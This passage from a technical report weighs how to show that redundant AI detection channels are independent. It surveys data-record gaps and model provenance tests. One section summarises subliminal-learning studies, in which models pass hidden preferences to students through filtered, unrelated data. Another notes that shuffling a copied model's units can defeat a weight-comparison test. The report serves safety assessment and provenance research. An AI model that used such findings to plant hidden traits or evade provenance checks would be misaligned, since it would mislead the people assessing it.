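| Guideline and its earlier versions | Not asked for | Partly: labeling procedures | Partly: types of labels |
| Pre-labeling models | Not asked for | Partly: third-party tools | Not asked for |
| Pretrained base models | Partly: the model a developer modified | Asked for | Not asked for |
| Synthetic data | Partly: models that generated it | Partly: how the developer obtained the data | Partly: whether the developer used any |

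A developer could comply with all three without naming any labeling firm. The high-risk documentation comes closest to requiring such detail, because an authority could reasonably expect the labeling procedures to include the guideline, but a developer may still describe the procedure in general terms. The public summary could help with base models. If two detectors both started from general-purpose models, the summaries might show that those models had a large public dataset in common, but could not establish that they had no data in common, since smaller datasets need not be named.

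Wan and colleagues expect the EU summary to improve scores in future editions of the Index, whose new questions they aligned with the template. Better scores would show that companies publish more about their sources, but the summary would still not cover labelers or guidelines.

### When the channels share nothing

Missing records can make an independence claim fail even if it is true. Suppose the two railway models have no shared ancestor. One company's employees labeled its color video in 2019, following rules they wrote themselves. University students labeled the other company's thermal video under different rules. The employees have since left, the university project has closed, and both companies have only the video and the labels.

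An assessor would receive the same files if both companies had hired the same subcontractor, so the files can't show whether they did. The companies therefore can't use the product rule to reduce testing, although they did nothing to make their channels dependent.

Even a small rate of missing records has this effect if the channels use many datasets. To reach a verdict of "disjoint", the assessor needs to know who labeled every dataset on both sides. The table shows the chance that all of this is recorded if each dataset's labelers are recorded with the same probability, independently of the others. The rates of 12% and 75% come from the studies of dataset cards and Twitter papers, and the other two are hypothetical.

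| Chance that a dataset's labelers are recorded | 1 dataset per channel | 5 per channel | 10 per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.4% | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.001% |
| 75% | 56% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

In practice, gaps tend to cluster, because some companies record nearly everything and others very little. Two careful companies would therefore do better than the table suggests. But the table covers only one type of record, and the datasets also need records of their guidelines, tools and sources. The 75% rate also overstates how often labelers can be identified, because Geiger and others counted papers that gave any information about them, even a description like "two graduate students".

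A developer without records might argue that a shared ancestor is unlikely, given how many labeling firms there are. Suppose the assessor accepts this and puts the chance of a shared workforce at only 10%. Assume also that a shared workforce would make channel B repeat one percent of channel A's failures, and that the channels would otherwise fail independently. If each channel fails once in 10,000 cases, the expected rate of joint failure is

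0.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

which is about 11 times the product rule's figure. To keep the expected rate within twice that figure, the assessor would have to be about 99% sure that the workforces differ. A general impression that there are many labeling firms can't justify that much confidence, but two payroll lists might.

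## Testing finished models and datasets when records are missing

If nobody recorded where the data came from, an assessor can still examine the finished models and whatever data the developers kept. Researchers have devised statistical tests for signs of common ancestry in both. Many are meant to catch companies that copy another company's language model, so "independent" usually means only "not copied", which is not enough to show that redundant channels are independent.

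### Comparing two models' weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models descend from the same starting weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. Because they treat only the starting weights as random, two models with separately drawn starting weights count as independent, even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

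The test works because the units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order. If an engineer swaps unit 5 with unit 9, along with all their connections, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. In two independent models, unit 5 of one has no reason to resemble unit 5 of the other more than it resembles any other unit. But if a developer copied a model and fine-tuned it (trained it further), unit 5 usually still resembles the original unit 5. The permutation test looks for this match in position:

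1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the units of the first model at random, moving each unit's connections with it.
3. Measure the similarity again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 99 shuffled versions.
5. Count the shuffled versions that are at least as similar to the second model as the unshuffled one was. Add one and divide by 100 to get the p-value.

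If the models are independent, the unshuffled version is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 100, so a p-value of 0.01 occurs by chance once in 100 tests. This is the lowest p-value that 99 shuffles can give. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster method, which pairs each unit of one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether the pairs follow the original order. Combining the results from all 32 layers can give p-values too small for a computer's usual number format.

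The researchers ran the tests on 21 public models that share the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. Six came from separate training runs, and the rest were fine-tuned versions. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 had a common ancestor, and the tests found all 69. These included pairs with Llemma, a fine-tuned model whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. Comparing outputs worked less well. CodeLlama derives from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of the unrelated model Amber did.

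A supplier could defeat the permutation test by shuffling the units of a copied model. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that withstands this and works across architectures. They used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as valid p-values would be.

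The experiment most relevant to redundant channels checked for false alarms. The researchers trained two models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. Across four stages of training, the lowest of 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests. The models are independent by the researchers' definition, so the tests were right not to flag them. But both models were trained on the same documents, so an assessor comparing their lineages would conclude that they are shared.

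The test can therefore check whether two channels started from the same pretrained base model, which is one question from the list of records. The assessor needs both sets of weights, but the two companies don't have to show them to each other. Someone would also have to validate the method on pedestrian detectors, since Zhu and colleagues tested only language models.

### Traces of the training order

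*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests model provenance using the fact that language models tend to give higher probabilities to text from late in training than to text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training text at random, so a model from a different training run can reflect a given run's order only by coincidence.

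To test whether a suspect model derives from its own model, a developer samples passages from its training text and notes when each appeared in training. It then correlates that order with the probability the suspect model gives each passage. Because some passages are easier to predict than others, the developer can first subtract the values that a model known to be unrelated gives the same passages. This subtraction reduced the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

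The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can test many passages. With a million passages, the standard error is about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training data. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six of these models. The three weakest results for Pythia came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

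The tester doesn't need the suspect model's weights, and can estimate the probabilities even if the model returns only text. The task is much harder if the tester can't query the model and has only some text it generated. Searching the training data for matching phrases required several hundred thousand tokens of the suspect model's text. Retraining copies of the tester's own model on reshuffled data required only 320 tokens, but the experiments used very small models.

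The tester needs the training text in its original order. This limits the method's use when records are missing, because a developer that kept the order of every example has probably kept the list of its datasets too. Developers may also be unwilling to show the record to an outside assessor. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose running the test on whatever part the developer will disclose, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. Any random subset of a shuffled record gives a valid test, although a smaller subset is less likely to detect a connection.

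"Independent" here means that a model does not derive from one particular training run. The researchers illustrate this with two Pythia models trained on nearly the same collection of text in different orders. One reflected the order of its own run, and the other showed almost no correlation with that order. This test therefore also fails to detect a shared dataset.

The method can also check existing records. According to its documentation, one widely used Pythia model was trained on deduplicated text, but the test gave strong evidence for the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found another error in the Pythia family. A set of models that were supposed to have different random starting weights did not, and the researchers had to train new ones.

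### Questions that reveal a copied model

Some tests need no training record. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) starts with multiple-choice questions that a source model gets wrong. It keeps those on which the source model picks the same wrong option by a clear margin, however the options are ordered, and on which an unrelated model rarely picks that option. It then puts these questions to the suspect model and counts the matching answers. The name comes from manuscript studies, in which scholars trace copies through the variants they have inherited.

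Selected questions distinguish related models from unrelated ones much better than random questions do. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of the source model agreed with it 32 times and an unrelated model 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs while flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. The tester needs the source model's probabilities for each option but only written answers from the suspect model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect model's supplier does not know the questions and has not tried to evade the test.

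Two models count as unrelated here if neither derives from the other or from a common model, even if their training was similar. To check whether models that sort inputs into categories are related, testers already choose inputs close to the boundary between two categories and see whether both models place them on the same side. A test of this kind might suit detectors better than one made of exam questions.

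Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that models trained separately on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own derivatives. Such a resemblance is a false alarm for a company enforcing a license, but it is still a warning sign for an independence claim, because two channels that make the same unusual mistakes are a problem whether or not one is a copy of the other. Measuring the correlation between their errors tests for this directly.

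### Near-duplicate search

An assessor who has both training datasets can compare them directly. File hashes find only exact copies, so the assessor also needs a fingerprint that changes little when someone brightens or re-encodes an image. One simple method shrinks each image to a small grid of brightness values and writes 1 for every cell brighter than the image's average and 0 for the others. Here is an invented example with a grid of nine cells:

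| Image | Brightness, row by row | Average | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame in channel A's data | 200 190 180, 90 60 80, 40 30 50 | 102 | 111 000 000 |
| Brightened copy in channel B's data | 212 199 191, 101 71 88, 52 39 62 | 113 | 111 000 000 |
| Unrelated night scene | 20 25 180, 30 160 40, 150 35 30 | 74 | 001 010 100 |
| Unrelated street by day | 230 240 220, 100 95 110, 70 60 80 | 134 | 111 000 000 |

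The search finds the copy and correctly rejects the night scene. It also wrongly matches an unrelated street, because many daytime scenes have a bright sky above a dark road. Longer fingerprints make such mistakes rarer. With 64 cells, of which up to ten may differ, two unrelated images would match about once in 100 million comparisons if each cell's value were a coin toss. But comparing 400,000 images with 120,000 others takes 48 billion comparisons, so about 480 pairs would still match by chance, and more in practice because street scenes look alike. Someone has to check the matching pairs, but this is much less work than tracing old contracts.

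A confirmed match shows that the two datasets have an image in common, or at least two frames from the same recording. If the search finds no match, the datasets may still share images, because it could miss one that someone had cropped heavily or mirrored. It would also miss the shared measurement campaign in the earlier railway example, because a color picture and a thermal picture of the same scene have different patterns of light and dark. Times and positions would reveal that connection if the files still contain them.

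The assessor can also ask each company for fingerprints instead of images, but both have to use the same method.

### Membership inference

Sometimes a company has a trained model but no longer has its training data. Membership inference can estimate whether a particular example was in the data. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they trained on, but they also do well on easy examples they have never seen. The strongest methods therefore train many reference models, some with the example and some without it, and check which group the model in question resembles.

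In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to find out how well membership inference works at scale. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen example from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 for models with 10 million to one billion parameters trained for one pass over their data. For the largest model, it was 0.553.

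An AUC of 0.7 is too low to show reliably whether a single example was in the training data. If the scores of training examples and outside examples followed two bell curves of equal width, a tester who accepted 1% false alarms would recognize only about 6% of the training examples. Methods without reference models need less computation but do worse. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.49 to 0.59 for existing methods. Some earlier studies reported about 0.8, but they used recent text as the outside examples, so their methods may have detected the text's age instead.

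Training on the same data more than once makes it easier to detect that a model used that data. Hayes and colleagues trained one model on its whole dataset once and another on half the dataset twice, and the AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. Developers commonly train image detectors for many passes, so these models might be easier to test, but the experiments covered only language models.

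It is easier to tell whether a model was trained on a whole dataset than on one example. Even if a test on single examples has an AUC of 0.55, the bell curves of scores for training examples and outside examples would be about 0.18 standard deviations apart. With 10,000 examples from the suspected dataset and 10,000 outside examples, the average scores would differ by more than 12 standard errors. The outside examples have to come from the same kind of source, and the tester has to be sure that the model was not trained on them, which is hard to establish without records.

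Here "independent" would mean that the examples tested were not in the model's training data. The test can't show who labeled them. It also wouldn't connect the hypothetical lidar channel with dataset A1, which influenced that channel only through draft labels.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can also connect two models without any visible overlap. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favorite animal more often than it did before this training.

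The original condition for transfer was that teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with separate starting weights, and two later experiments had consistent results. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned some of its teacher's letter-counting skill by training on answers to unrelated questions, but a student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models.

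A shared base model makes transfer much stronger, but Tang and colleagues dispute that it is strictly required. In their experiments with number sequences, 97% of Pythia students with the same base model as their teacher picked up more of the preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. Among Pythia students whose starting weights and data order differed from their teacher's, 19% did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile and saw it vanish when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues still observed it when training all the weights.

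Preferences can also pass between models that process or generate images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student copies of a text-and-image model only on number sequences. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures shifted toward the teacher's favorite subject. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports transfer through numbers from an unrelated visual task, though its strength varied by model and preference. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions a preference for a fruit that passed between image generators through the pictures they made.

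These experiments mostly tested harmless preferences, and none tested whether a blind spot can pass from one pedestrian detector to another. But they do mean that an assessor can't clear machine-generated training data by inspecting its content. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference survived strict filtering of paraphrased text and concludes that tracking provenance may still be effective. To assess two channels, an assessor needs records showing which model generated the data and whether that model shares a base with either channel.

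### Positive and negative results

A positive result from any of these tests can refute an independence claim, because one shared ancestor is enough. A negative result rarely supports the claim, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Test | What "independent" means | What the tester needs | Detects separate training on one dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Separate random starting weights | Both models' weights | No |
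| Training order | Not derived from one training run | One model's ordered training data, the other's probabilities or answers | No |
| Selected questions | No derivation from each other or a common model | One model's probabilities, the other's answers | Not designed to |
| Near-duplicate search | No recognizable copies in both datasets | Both datasets or their fingerprints | Yes, if the copies are recognizable |
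| Membership inference | The tested examples were not in the training data | The examples, the model's errors on them, often many reference models | Sometimes |

All five tests could be negative for the invented camera and lidar channels, even though workforce W, guideline G-A v2 and dataset A1 are ancestors of both.

Even when the only question is whether two models are related by derivation, a test's error rates limit what a negative result can prove. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the models are related or not. At the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, a positive result raises the probability that they are related to about 99%. A negative result lowers it only to 11%, because the test misses 12.2% of related pairs. Positive results also need care when an assessor makes many comparisons. Checking a channel against 100 unrelated models at a 1% false-alarm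 rate would produce one false match on average.

Negative results from comparing weights are more convincing. If a test catches 69 related pairs out of 69, its miss rate is probably below about 4%, although the true uncertainty is larger because the same models appear in many of the pairs. Unless a supplier has tried to hide a copy, an assessor could reasonably accept a negative result as evidence that two models don't share a base. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gives negative results a stated error rate. Its method narrows a list of candidate source models to a set that should include every true relative at a confidence level chosen in advance. One intended use is defending a company accused of copying. This requires proof of absence, as showing independence does. The method can't identify a source missing from the original list.

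The verdict for most parts of an independence claim therefore remains "unknown" after a negative test.

### Signs of a shared labeler or guideline

None of these tests identifies a shared labeling guideline. The closest experiment concerns a shared labeler. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a model with a hidden preference for one animal judged pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a student model on its choices. The student's preferences shifted toward that animal, and away from it when the researchers reversed the choices. The effect was uneven and weakest for pandas. The experiment shows that a labeler's bias can pass through labels that record only a choice between two answers, but it does not provide a way to identify the labeler from a finished model.

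An assessor with both datasets could look for the guideline's effects instead. New labelers, working from new instructions, would label a random sample from each dataset, and the assessor would list what the old labels had left out. If one image in a hundred contains someone sitting on the ground, a sample of 2,000 images from each dataset should include about 20 such people. If the old labels omitted nearly all of them in both datasets, the channels share a gap that matters to the safety case, whatever its origin. The check depends on the new instructions not repeating the old mistake. It can also miss rare cases, since a sample of this size would probably contain no wheelchair users if they appear in one image in 10,000.

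Showing that the gap came from one document is harder, because two teams can make the same decision separately. As with copied manuscripts, an odd shared detail is better evidence than a sensible one. Suppose two camera datasets label people only if they are at least 23 pixels tall. That would suggest the cutoff was copied from one guideline to the other, or into both from a third. A cutoff at 20 pixels would be much weaker evidence, since two writers could easily have chosen the same round number.
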